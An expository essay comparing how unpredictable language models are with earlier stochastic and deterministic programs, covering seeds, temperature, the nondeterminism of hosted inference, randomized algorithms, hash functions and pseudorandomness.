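# Unpredictable programs before and after machine learning: whether modern AI differs in kind from earlier software

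## The argument that unpredictable software is nothing new

Long before anyone built the large neural networks behind today's chatbots and image generators, programmers did not always know what their programs would produce. Some writers on AI think the unpredictability of modern AI is the same old feature of computing. Others think a system that gets its behaviour from training on data is a different kind of thing from a program that somebody wrote.

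An exchange from January 2024 contains both positions. In *AI Is Not Software* (2024), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Manheim argued that generative AI differs from ordinary programs in how people make, run, repair and use it. A programmer decides what the computer should do and writes instructions for doing it. The developers of a generative model instead choose a structure and data, and an algorithm then "grows" a huge set of numbers that no human directly chose. When the model runs, those numbers determine how probable each possible response is.

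Conventional software and generative models are also repaired differently. A programmer can check software against test cases set in advance, and anyone with access to a faulty program's code can rewrite it. For a generative model, Manheim wrote, nobody lists the required features beforehand. Developers score the finished model on benchmarks used for humans, and they change its behaviour by training it further or rewording their requests. Manheim thought the difference in use was perhaps the smallest, with a search engine finding an existing photograph and an image generator making a new one. AI does need software to run, but so do photographs and video meetings, and debugging is not how people fix a meeting that went badly.

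One commenter replied that a program with random or random-looking outputs is still software, so a model does not stop being software because people don't expect its output. Another, titotal, commenting under Manheim's essay, granted that the output of AI code is unpredictable but asked whether the same was not true of a weather-forecasting package.

### Programs, seeds and trained models

A program is a list of instructions that turns an input, such as a number or a sentence, into an output. *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* (Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas, 2024) gives the example of an instruction that adds 1 to a stored value x. If x was A, it becomes A + 1, and every other stored value stays the same. When every instruction in a program has an effect this definite, the starting contents of memory and the inputs determine every later step. The paper calls such a program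 "nominally deterministic".

A deterministic program can still produce numbers that look random by starting from a number called the seed and applying a fixed rule over and over. A simple rule might be to multiply by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. With the seed 7, the first five results are always 6, 1, 8, 11, and 10. Real generators use far more elaborate rules, but the same seed still gives the same numbers. Programmers call such numbers pseudorandom. A stochastic program is one whose behavior depends on random or pseudorandom numbers.

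A neural network is a large piece of arithmetic. It multiplies its input numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative values with zero, and feeds the output into another round of the same. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges describes the ingredients as matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, and points out that people understand this mathematics, since somebody has to write it as code. But according to Gyges, people mostly do not understand how the finished networks do what they do.

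The weights come from training. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight and should return 6 for the input 2. The weight starts at 1, so the output is 2, which is 4 too low. A training procedure might add a fifth of the shortfall to the weight. That makes the weight 1.8 and the output 3.6. The next adjustment makes the weight 2.28 and the output 4.56, and after enough rounds the weight settles close to 3. A person wrote the adjustment rule and supplied the example, but nobody typed in the 3. Developers train a large model by adjusting billions of weights at once in this way, using a vast number of examples.

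Running a trained model means putting an input through its arithmetic while the weights stay fixed. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the input is text and the arithmetic gives a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Suppose "cat" gets 0.6, "dog" 0.3 and "fox" 0.1. The program then generates a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.6 selects "cat", one from there to 0.9 selects "dog", and anything higher selects "fox". The program adds the selected word to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the selection is, and a low temperature makes the most likely word even more likely. The University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026), a teaching page, shows one model answering the same request for an unconventional cat name three times. At a low temperature, all three answers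 are versions of "Sir Whiskerflame von Purrington". At a medium temperature, the answers include "Sir Whiskerflame of the Midnight Snack".

So a language model, as people normally run it, is a stochastic program. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) gives a formal definition that treats language models and image-generating diffusion models as programs that use pseudorandom numbers, and includes deterministic functions as a special case.

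If a model's randomness comes from a seed, fixing the seed should fix the reply. *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, an essay on AI coding tools, gives a small demonstration. Its author asked a version of Meta's Llama model for a one-sentence science-fiction story about a broken robot, once with the temperature at zero, once at 0.7 with the seed 42, and once at 0.7 with no seed. When the author ran the script again, the zero-temperature and seeded requests each returned the same sentence as before, while the unseeded request returned a new one.

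Models running on a commercial provider's computers, however, can give different outputs for the same input, even under settings meant to prevent this. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, by Atıl, Aykent and colleagues, starts from this common observation. One popular guess, which *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) calls the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis, is that rounding causes the variation. Computers round the results of their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and processors working in parallel do not always finish in the same order.

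### The continuity argument

The reply about random-looking outputs, written out in full, is an argument with three premises:

1. Some earlier programs gave outputs that their designers could not state in advance.
2. What sets modern AI apart, according to those who think it different, is that its designers cannot state its outputs in advance.
3. A feature that AI shares with earlier software cannot set AI apart in kind.

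Therefore AI is not different in kind on this ground. The name for this from here on is the continuity argument.

The version of this argument in the thread is about chance, but a hash function is a stronger example. A hash function is a fixed rule that turns any input into a short, scrambled-looking value, always the same for the same input. It involves no randomness, yet its designer cannot say what value a new input will get without doing the calculation. A stochastic program is a weaker example because someone could object that it is unpredictable only because its author deliberately added randomness.

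Support for the first premise is easy to find. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) defines a process as non-deterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs, and notes that many randomised programs fit this definition, including some older than the Internet. Ordinary programs are not perfectly repeatable either. Ladkin and colleagues list ways a program that is deterministic in theory can give different results on a real machine, from processor faults to failures caused by heat or humidity. Guy Raveh, another commenter under Manheim's essay, made a similar complaint from experience at work. He said that results also depend on system settings, available resources and who else is using the machine, so a programmer's idea of what the software does is at best an educated guess.

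The second premise is about what other people believe, and many of them have stated this belief in print. *AI is probabilistic* (2025) argues that computers have always produced predictable outputs and that language models are a new, unpredictable kind of computing. It attributes surprises in older software to bugs or to randomness that a programmer introduced, and holds that anyone can reproduce both by recreating the exact conditions. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, calls language models fundamentally different because they are non-deterministic by design. A model asked twice to add error handling to the same function may write validation checks the first time and logging the second.

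Axios' *AI's scariest mystery* (2023) also contrasts generative AI with decades of systems that gave the same output for the same input, but its main concern is that the makers of generative AI often can neither predict nor explain what it does. *Developing a Grounded View of AI* (2025) sees a fundamental departure from traditional computer engineering, and its complaint is that nobody can fully specify the behaviour in advance or check the outputs against a single expected result. What is missing is a specification, a statement made before anyone builds the program of what will count as correct. The same complaint would apply to a model that always gave the same reply to the same request.

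The third premise is that a feature two kinds share cannot be what separates them. Whales and sharks both swim, for example, so swimming cannot be what separates mammals from fish, though some other feature might. The continuity argument likewise rules out only unpredictability as a difference in kind between modern AI and earlier software, and there may be others.

*Nondeterminism's not the problem* rejects the popular comparison between language models and compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, but not because language models involve chance. A compiler could choose at random which of the processor's storage slots to use for each value. Compiling the same code twice would then almost certainly produce two different files, but both would do what the programmer wrote. The essay argues that the comparison fails because a programming language has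 published rules about what each instruction means, 892 pages of them for Java, while a request in English has none.

Some defenders of continuity also dispute the other grounds. *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, a polemic, divides a chatbot into code that people wrote and understand and a large set of numbers, which it argues is data. It likens this data to a search engine's index, which also comes from running mathematics over scraped web pages and which nobody could claim to understand at full size. *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, a preprint from May 2026, disputes the claim that people do not know how neural networks work, arguing that people designed and built them. The numbered argument above does not depend on either of these arguments.

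### Four questions about an unknown output

The phrase "cannot state in advance" is loose, and the conclusion follows only if the phrase means the same thing in the first and second premises. Four questions help to clarify its meaning.

Whether a program's output is predictable depends on what the observer knows. A player in an online card game cannot predict the next card, but the operator, who has the code and the seed, can work it out. Similarly, the numbers 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 have no obvious pattern, but anyone who knows the toy rule above can tell that the next is 5. The continuity argument is about designers, who usually know more than users, though a designer who has not seen the seed cannot predict the next card any better than the player can.

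Ladkin and colleagues point out that one could in principle predict a pseudorandom generator's output by working through its instructions one at a time. This would take much longer than running the generator, and for some generators it would take more computing than anyone could reasonably obtain. They call this "resource-constrainedly unpredictable". The output follows from what the designer knows, but the designer lacks the computing resources to derive it.

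Output prediction means saying what a program will return on a particular input before running it, while property prediction means saying something true of its behaviour over many inputs. If a program reads a seed and prints one roll of a six-sided die, nobody can do better than guess its output for the seed 42 without doing the generator's arithmetic. Its properties are easy to predict. Every seed gives a whole number from 1 to 6, and if the generator is good, 6,000 different seeds will give about 1,000 sixes. In roughly nineteen out of twenty such batches, the count will lie between 943 and 1,057. Casinos make money because they can predict results over many bets without predicting any single one. *LLM assisted coding is not deterministic* (2026) lists casino odds over many trials as predictable though not deterministic, and the weather as deterministic though predictable only to a limited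 extent.

Predicting a program's output is a separate problem from explaining it. Prediction comes before the program runs, while explanation comes afterwards and means following the steps that led to the output. The toy generator's output takes seconds to explain: 7 times 5 is 35, plus 3 is 38, and 38 leaves 6 when divided by 16. A process is opaque to a person who cannot follow or check the relevant steps, even if the same seed always gives the same answer. The complaint in Axios that makers can neither predict nor explain their systems therefore combines two claims. Titotal's remarks in the 2024 thread mostly concern explanation. Titotal wrote that a neural network returns the same output given the same input and seeds, and that anyone running it can stop it halfway, change some of the numbers and see what happens.

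## Programs that use chance

Programmers have used random numbers since the 1940s. In 1946 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, while recovering from an illness, wondered how often he could expect to win a game of solitaire. The exact calculation was too hard, but he realised he could more easily play a hundred games and count the wins. He and John von Neumann then applied the idea to the behaviour of neutrons in fissile material, which the Los Alamos weapons laboratory was studying. A computer followed one imaginary neutron at a time, used random-looking numbers to decide whether it bounced, escaped or split a nucleus, and counted the results. Their colleague Nicholas Metropolis named this the Monte Carlo method, after the casino.

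People who use the method know roughly how far off the program's answer is likely to be, even though they don't know the correct answer beforehand. If a program plays 10,000 randomly shuffled games of solitaire by a fixed strategy, then at least about 95% of the time, the share it wins will be within one percentage point of the true chance of winning, whatever that chance is. Halving that margin takes four times as many games.

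### Quicksort: the running time is random

Some programs use chance and never give a wrong answer. Quicksort, which Tony Hoare published in 1961, puts a list of numbers in order. The program picks one number, called the pivot, and compares every other number with it. Smaller numbers go to the left of the pivot and larger ones to the right. The program then does the same to each side until no side has more than one number left. In the randomised version, it picks each pivot at random.

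Randomized quicksort can take a different number of comparisons each time it sorts the list 4, 7, 1, 9, 3. If the first pivot is 4, four comparisons put 1 and 3 on the left and 7 and 9 on the right. Each pair needs one more comparison, so the whole sort takes six. If the first pivot is 1, everything else goes to the right. If the next pivots are 9 and then 3, the program makes four, three, two and one comparisons, for a total of ten. Both runs produce the same sorted list, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9.

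When a program sorts a list using randomly chosen pivots, each round of comparisons puts the pivot in its final place, with everything smaller on one side and everything larger on the other. This is true whichever number the program picks, so the designer can promise a sorted list without knowing the pivots.

The number of comparisons does depend on the pivots, but its average is easy to work out. Consider the numbers that belong in places i and j of the sorted list. The program compares them only if one of them becomes a pivot before any number that belongs between them does, since a pivot from in between would send them to opposite sides. There are j − i + 1 numbers from place i to place j, all equally likely to come up first, so the chance of a comparison is 2/(j − i + 1). In the example, 3 and 4 are neighbours and the program always compares them, while it compares 1 and 9 with probability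 2/5. Adding up these chances for every pair in a list of n different numbers gives the expected number of comparisons:

2(n + 1)Hₙ − 4n, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

The average is 7.4 comparisons for five numbers and about 10,986 for 1,000 numbers. A run on 1,000 numbers can take as few as 7,987 comparisons or as many as 499,500, but the standard deviation is only about 640, so most runs are fairly close to the average. The probability of the worst case is less than 1 in 10^2200.

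Choosing pivots at random makes the sorting program more predictable in speed, which matters to its users. If the program always used the first number as the pivot, it would make 499,500 comparisons to sort a list of 1,000 numbers that was already in order, and people often give sorting programs such lists. With random pivots, the average is 10,986 comparisons for every list of 1,000 different numbers, including one that somebody has arranged to slow the program down.

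### Testing for primes: the answer can be wrong

Encryption software often needs prime numbers hundreds of digits long, and checking whether a number that size is prime by trying every possible divisor would take far too long. The software usually uses the Miller–Rabin test instead, which Michael Rabin developed in 1980 from a 1976 test by Gary Miller.

To test an odd number n, the program halves n − 1 until it reaches an odd number d. It picks a random number a, called the base, between 2 and n − 2, raises a to the power d, and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. If the remainder is 1 or n − 1, n passes the round. Otherwise the program repeatedly squares the remainder, divides by n and keeps the new remainder, up to one time fewer than it halved n − 1. If n − 1 appears as a remainder, n passes. If it never does, n is composite, meaning it is a product of smaller numbers.

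For n = 91, one halving takes 90 to 45, so there is no squaring to do. With the base 2, the remainder of 2⁴⁵ is 57, and the test correctly reports that 91 is composite (it is 7 × 13). With the base 9, the test fails to detect this. Since 9³ is 729, one more than 8 × 91, every power of 9³ leaves the remainder 1, including 9⁴⁵. The test fails for 16 of the 88 bases the program could pick.

A prime always passes, so a number that fails is certainly composite. If n is prime, Fermat's little theorem guarantees that a to the power n − 1 leaves the remainder 1 when divided by n, and the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1. The repeated squaring therefore either starts at 1 or reaches n − 1 before it reaches 1. A composite number can also pass, but only for at most a quarter of the bases. The probability that a given composite passes twenty rounds with independently chosen bases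 is at most 4⁻²⁰, or about 9 in 10¹³.

That figure is the chance that a composite number passes, which is different from the chance that a number that passes is composite. About 1 in 345 random odd numbers of 300 digits is prime, so there are about 344 composites for every prime. The chance that a number that passes twenty rounds is composite could therefore be as high as about 3 in 10 billion. In practice it is much lower, because for most large composites far fewer than a quarter of the bases are misleading. The bound also depends on the bases being random. If a program always used the base 2, anyone who knew this could give it 2,047, which passes even though it is 23 × 89.

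Computer scientists call quicksort a Las Vegas algorithm because chance affects its running time but never its correctness. Miller–Rabin is a Monte Carlo algorithm, which means its running time has a fixed limit but chance can make its answer wrong. In both cases the designer knows what a right answer is and has proved something about every possible input before the program runs.

### How much the chance matters

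Primality testing no longer needs chance, at least in theory. Miller's original test used none, but its correctness depended on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a then unproved statement about the distribution of primes. According to Eric Bach's *Explicit bounds for primality testing and related problems* (1990), if the hypothesis holds, every composite number m has a base no larger than 2(log m)², using the natural logarithm, that shows it is composite. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four computer checks of the proof, all of which finished without errors. A program can therefore test a 300-digit number with certainty by trying about 950,000 bases in order, though trying twenty random ones is much faster.

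In October 2026 OpenAI proved a more general result, L = RL = BPL, for programs with very little memory. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, notes that the company has since released a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean. The equation means that if a program can solve a yes-or-no problem with random numbers and a memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, another program can solve it with about as little memory and no random numbers.

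The same post works through an older proof that treats a program's random digits r as a second input alongside the ordinary input x. Whether the program accepts x is then a fixed function of x and r, and a program that doesn't use chance can compute that function. A program whose behavior seems to be settled only as it runs is therefore an ordinary program with an input that nobody has looked at yet.

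### How a language model picks the next word

A language model's use of chance fits this description too. Its arithmetic ends with a score for every item in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments, called tokens. The scores can be any numbers, including negative ones, so the program has to convert them into probabilities. It does this with a formula called softmax, in which zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature and pᵢ is the resulting probability:

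pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)).

Here exp(z) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power z, and K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1.

Suppose "cat", "dog" and "fox" have the scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 the formula doubles each score before taking the exponential, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the pseudorandom number for this step is 0.70, the program picks "dog" at temperature 1 and "cat" at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time instead.

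One draw can have large effects, because the chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next scores. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, gives the example of a customer-service program that acts on a model's output. The model has an invented probability of 0.637 of looking up the customer's order, 0.202 of passing the case to a human, 0.142 of asking a question and 0.019 of denying the request. About one customer in fifty would be refused, while most others with the same complaint would have their order looked up.

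With a fixed seed, a model still produces the same reply every time, however long the reply is. Hydari and Iqbal argue that two copies of a model with the same weights, the same text and pseudorandom generators in the same state must pick the same first token. Their text and generator states then still match, so they must also pick the same second token, and so on to the end. The tutorial includes a script that tests this on two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small, old language model.

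### A thousand replies at temperature zero

The argument assumes that the same text always gives exactly the same scores, but on a commercial server it often doesn't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave the large model Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They set the temperature to zero, which removes random draws, and still got 80 different replies, the most common of which came up 78 times.

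All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the point where they give Feynman's date of birth and begin to state the place. They diverged at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City".

Many people guessed that rounding and parallel processors were to blame, and they were half right, because the order of additions can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because it doesn't keep enough digits to store the 0.1 next to such a large number. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. But the same additions in the same order always round in the same way, and He and colleagues found that a language model's calculations rarely depend on which processor finishes first. When they repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the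 results were identical to the last digit.

The order of the additions was changing for another reason, which was how busy the server was. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size varies with demand. To stay fast, the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. This can change the last digits of a user's scores, which is enough to swap the two best tokens if they are almost tied. The researchers rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 replies then came out the same.

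So this variation came from an input that users couldn't see. The server was deterministic, since an identical set of requests would have produced identical replies. Random draws can make the problem worse. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several kinds of processor and batch sizes, and found that probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly changed while those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed significantly. If a draw lands very near the boundary between "cat" and "dog", a small change in their probabilities can shift the boundary past the draw and change the word, even with the same seed.

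Making replies exactly repeatable slows a model down. In one test by He and colleagues, on a smaller model, a batch of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 with an improved version of the repeatable routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. SGLang also lets users set a seed for each request, which makes replies repeatable above temperature zero as well. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), software for serving models has begun to adopt these routines. Whether a model gives the same reply twice now depends largely on whether its operator is willing to accept the slowdown.

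### What a fixed seed leaves unknown

If an operator fixes the seed, the temperature and the order of every addition, the model will give the same reply to the same request for as long as nobody changes anything. This is useful for testing, because if a developer edits the instructions and the reply changes, the edit must be the cause. But the developer still has to run the model once to find out what the reply is. After their repair, Horace He and colleagues could be sure that 1,000 replies about Feynman would match, and could probably have guessed that physics would come up, but they could not have worked out the text without doing the model's arithmetic.

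Quicksort can choose its pivots at random, and its designer can still promise that the list will be sorted. A language model's designer can't promise that its next answer will be true, polite, or in the right language, even knowing every random number the model will use. Without randomness, quicksort would lose only a guarantee about speed, but the designer of a language model would still know almost as little about its replies. Trail of Bits complains that language models are non-deterministic by design, but an operator can largely switch that off. A programmer who then asked the model twice for error handling would get matching answers, but would still have to read one to see whether it was any good.

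This weakens the version of the continuity argument that a commenter made under Manheim's essay. People who find modern AI unpredictable would mostly still find it unpredictable without the random numbers, so it doesn't address their complaint to point out that older programs used them too, though the commenter was right that random outputs are not new in software.

Someone might object that chance in language models is new, because they draw from a distribution that nobody wrote down. A programmer who simulates a die roll knows the exact odds before running the program. The developers of a language model have to put the text through the network to find out that "cat" has a probability of 0.67, so the probabilities are outputs of the program, just as the words are.

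Language models do differ from dice in this way, but so do many older programs. Ulam knew that every order of the cards was equally likely, but he did not know the chance of winning, which was the reason for playing the games. A language model's developers can use his method too. They can calculate the probability of one particular reply by multiplying together the probabilities of its tokens. To calculate the probability that a reply mentions Queens, they would have to add up the probabilities of all the possible replies that do, and Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of 20 tokens. So a developer would generate 10,000 replies with different seeds and count those that mention Queens. The result would have a margin of error of one percentage point, the same as the solitaire program's.

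That margin applies only to one request. If a user words the question differently, the developer has to generate another 10,000 replies, because the first result may not hold for the new wording. The bound of one quarter in the Miller–Rabin test covers every composite number because it follows from a proof about arithmetic. Nobody has a comparable proof about how often a large language model's answers are wrong, and developers would need such a proof even for a model that always took its highest-scoring token.

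## Hash functions and questions no program can settle

A program that uses no randomness can still have results that nobody knows, often only because nobody has done the calculation yet. Few people could say offhand what the toy generator's twelfth number is when the seed is 7, but anyone who knows the rule can work out with a pencil in a minute that it is 3. Other results are infeasible to compute, which means that a method exists but would take more time or machinery than anyone could have. The generators that Ladkin and colleagues call "resource-constrainedly unpredictable" are of this kind. Still other questions are undecidable, which means that no program can answer every case correctly, however long it runs.

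Whether hash functions are a good example for the continuity argument depends on which kind of ignorance is at issue.

### Hashing for storage

Programmers first used hash functions to find things quickly. Hans Peter Luhn, an engineer at IBM, described the idea in 1953. Suppose a program keeps words in ten slots, numbered 0 to 9. To choose a slot, it adds up the positions of a word's letters in the alphabet and takes the last digit of the total. "Cat" gives 3 + 1 + 20 = 24 and goes into slot 4, while "dog" gives 26 and goes into slot 6. To look up "dog", the program repeats the sum and goes straight to slot 6. "Act" has the same letters as "cat", so it also goes into slot 4. Programmers call this a collision, and the usual remedy is to keep both words in the slot and check each one against the word being looked up.

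Too many collisions make the program slow. In 2011 Alexander Klink and Julian Wälde showed that an attacker could overload web servers by sending them many names that all hashed to the same slot. Developers of Python and other languages responded by mixing a secret seed into their hash functions, for much the same reason that quicksort picks its pivots at random.

In 1970 Burton Bloom published a way to save memory by accepting some mistakes. Suppose a web browser must warn users about a million harmful addresses without storing them. A Bloom filter could do this with a row of 10 million bits, all initially 0. For each harmful address, seven hash functions each pick a position in the row, and the program sets the bits there to 1. When a user visits an address, the program checks the bits at that address's seven positions. If any bit is 0, the address is not on the list, because adding it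 would have set all seven to 1. If all seven are 1, the program warns the user, but the warning may be false because a combination of other addresses may have set those bits.

The rate of false warnings is easy to work out. With n items, m bits and k hash functions, the program sets a bit kn times. Each time, it misses any particular bit with probability 1 − 1/m, so the bit is still 0 at the end with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn), which is very close to e^(−kn/m). A false warning needs k positions that all hold a 1, and its probability is therefore about

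(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

With ten bits per item and seven hash functions, kn/m is 0.7, about half the bits are 1, and the formula gives a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, so about 82 out of 10,000 harmless addresses will set off a warning. The designer cannot tell which addresses these will be without computing their hashes, but knows the rate before the program runs, and knows that every harmful address on the list will set off a warning. The rate depends on the hash functions spreading addresses about as evenly as random choices would. The letter-adding rule would do badly because it sends every rearrangement of a word to the same place.

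### Hash functions for security

Websites that store passwords need a hash function that spreads values evenly and is also hard to reverse. A careful site keeps only a hash value of each password, so that a thief who copies the file doesn't get the passwords. This protection fails if the thief can work backwards from the hash values, as anyone can with the letter-adding rule.

*The Beautiful Deception* (Towell, 2025) gives the standard three-part definition of a cryptographic hash function h. Preimage resistance means that nobody who has only a value y can feasibly find an input x with h(x) = y. Second-preimage resistance means that nobody who has one input can feasibly find a different one with the same value. Collision resistance is stronger still, and means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs that share a value. A task is infeasible in this sense if, for an n-bit output,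 every program whose running time grows no faster than some power of n has a negligible chance of success, one that eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on.

The most widely used of these functions, SHA-256, came from the US National Security Agency in the early 2000s. It turns an input of almost any length into 256 bits. The program first pads the input and cuts it into 512-bit blocks. It starts with eight fixed 32-bit numbers derived from the square roots of the first eight primes. For each block, it runs 64 rounds of rotating, combining and adding numbers, then adds the results to the eight numbers it had before the block. After the last block, it joins the eight numbers in order to form the hash value. Each step is easy to follow, and in 2014 the engineer Ken Shirriff worked through one round with pencil and paper in just under 17 minutes. At that speed, a short message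 would take about 18 hours.

The result still looks like nonsense. The words "hello" and "Hello" differ in a single bit in the usual encoding of text, and their SHA-256 values, written in base 16, are:

hello: 2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824

Hello: 185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969

These two values differ in 125 of their 256 bits, and two random values would differ in 128 on average. Cryptographers call this the avalanche effect. Because of it, someone looking for an input with a particular value gets no hint from a near miss and can only keep trying.

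The average length of a trial-and-error search is predictable. Suppose a program must find a message whose SHA-256 value begins with 20 zero bits. Each bit is 0 about half the time, so one attempt succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, and the search takes about a million attempts on average. About 6% of the time, it takes more than three million. Towell gives a short program that does this by attaching the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on to a message until one works. Bitcoin uses the same scheme, with many more zeros, so that adding to its records takes a lot of computation. Nobody can say beforehand which number will work, but anyone can quickly check a number once it has been found.

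Finding an input that produces a particular 256-bit value would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A collision, meaning two inputs with the same value, is easier to find. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs tried, so about 2¹²⁸ attempts should be enough. A machine making a billion billion attempts a second would need about 11 trillion years to make that many. Collisions must exist, since there are far more possible inputs than values, but nobody has published one for SHA-256.

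Hash functions involve two kinds of ignorance. The first is not knowing the hash of a new input until it is computed, which takes an ordinary computer about a microsecond. The second is not knowing which input produced a given hash, which is infeasible to work out. The continuity argument usually relies on the first kind, which also applies to the next reply of a language model with a fixed seed.

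The designers of SHA-256 know what a correct output is because the published specification defines it for every input, and programmers can check a new implementation against published examples. The designers know of no shortcut for finding an input that produces a given output, but they could try every input, and they can say how long that would take. Language models have no comparable specification that someone could use to look up the correct answer when a model's output is surprising.

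### Random-looking numbers and one-way functions

Pseudorandom generators depend on a similar lack of shortcuts. The toy generator is poor because its numbers 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 alternate between even and odd. Anyone who notices this can predict the last bit of every later number without knowing the seed.

Cryptographers want generators without any such pattern. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, a paper about what observers with limited computing power can learn from data, set out the usual definition. A generator G stretches a seed s of k random bits into a longer string. A test D is any program that reads a string of that length, runs in a time that grows no faster than some power of k, and returns 1 or 0. G is a pseudorandom generator if, for every such test,

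|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]| is negligible,

where u is a string of truly random bits and Pr means probability. In other words, no fast test can tell the generator's output from real randomness noticeably better than a coin toss could.

In 1982 Andrew Yao proved that this is equivalent to next-bit unpredictability, which means that no fast program that sees the output so far can predict the next bit with a probability noticeably above one half. One direction is simple, because a program that predicts bits can serve as a test. The other direction starts with a test that separates generated strings from random ones. If we change a random string into a generated one a bit at a time, the test's results must shift noticeably at some bit, and a program can use that shift to predict the bit.

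The definition also explains why programmers can safely use pseudorandom numbers in algorithms like quicksort. Finzi and colleagues point out that if randomised quicksort made noticeably more comparisons with a generator's numbers than with truly random ones, timing it would be a fast test for telling the two apart. No such test exists for a generator that meets the definition.

Towell builds an unpredictable program from a hash function. The program joins a secret 256-bit seed to the number 0, hashes the result and keeps the first eight bits as one item of its output, then does the same with 1, 2, 3 and so on. Anyone who has the seed can compute the millionth item directly, but someone who has only the first 999,999 items should be unable to predict it. Towell calls this kind of randomness "computational hardness in disguise". Alan Turing described a small program with a similar effect in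 1950.

A program can produce output that looks random, but its output can't meet the stricter definition of randomness that the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf gave in 1966. Under that definition, an infinite sequence is random only if no program can compress its beginnings by more than a fixed amount. A generator's output fails this test because the short generator and its seed are a compressed description of everything it will ever produce. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed and find the right one, so how random the output is depends on the observer's resources.

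All this depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse for most inputs. Multiplying two large primes is thought to be one. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. In 1999 Johan Håstad and three colleagues published a proof that any one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator. The converse also holds, so pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

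Cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also establish that P ≠ NP, the famous unproved statement that some problems are slow to solve even though their solutions are quick to check. Factoring is thought to be hard because long efforts to find a fast method on ordinary computers have failed. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes that people have studied the problem for about 350 years, and that a proof of its hardness would be "a wonderful result". Nobody has proved that SHA-256 is hard to reverse either. The figure of a million attempts for 20 zero bits also assumes that SHA-256's outputs behave like random values. Billions of trials have supported this assumption, but nobody has derived it from the design.

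### When the assumption fails

SHA-1, an older hash function from 1995 that the NSA also designed, shows that such an assumption can be wrong. It gives 160-bit values, so finding a collision should have taken about 2⁸⁰ attempts. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described a method that would take 2⁶⁹. In 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 value. Their calculation was equivalent to about 2⁶³ attempts, roughly 100,000 times fewer than intended.

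Every SHA-1 program still returned the values that the specification required, but the prediction that nobody would find two inputs with the same value turned out to be wrong. The designers had made this prediction because known attacks didn't work, which is weaker support than quicksort's designer has for saying that the list will be sorted. Cryptographers are a little like the developers of a language model, who also rely on tests that have not yet turned up a failure. But the cryptographers' claim was exact enough that everybody agreed one pair of files had refuted it.

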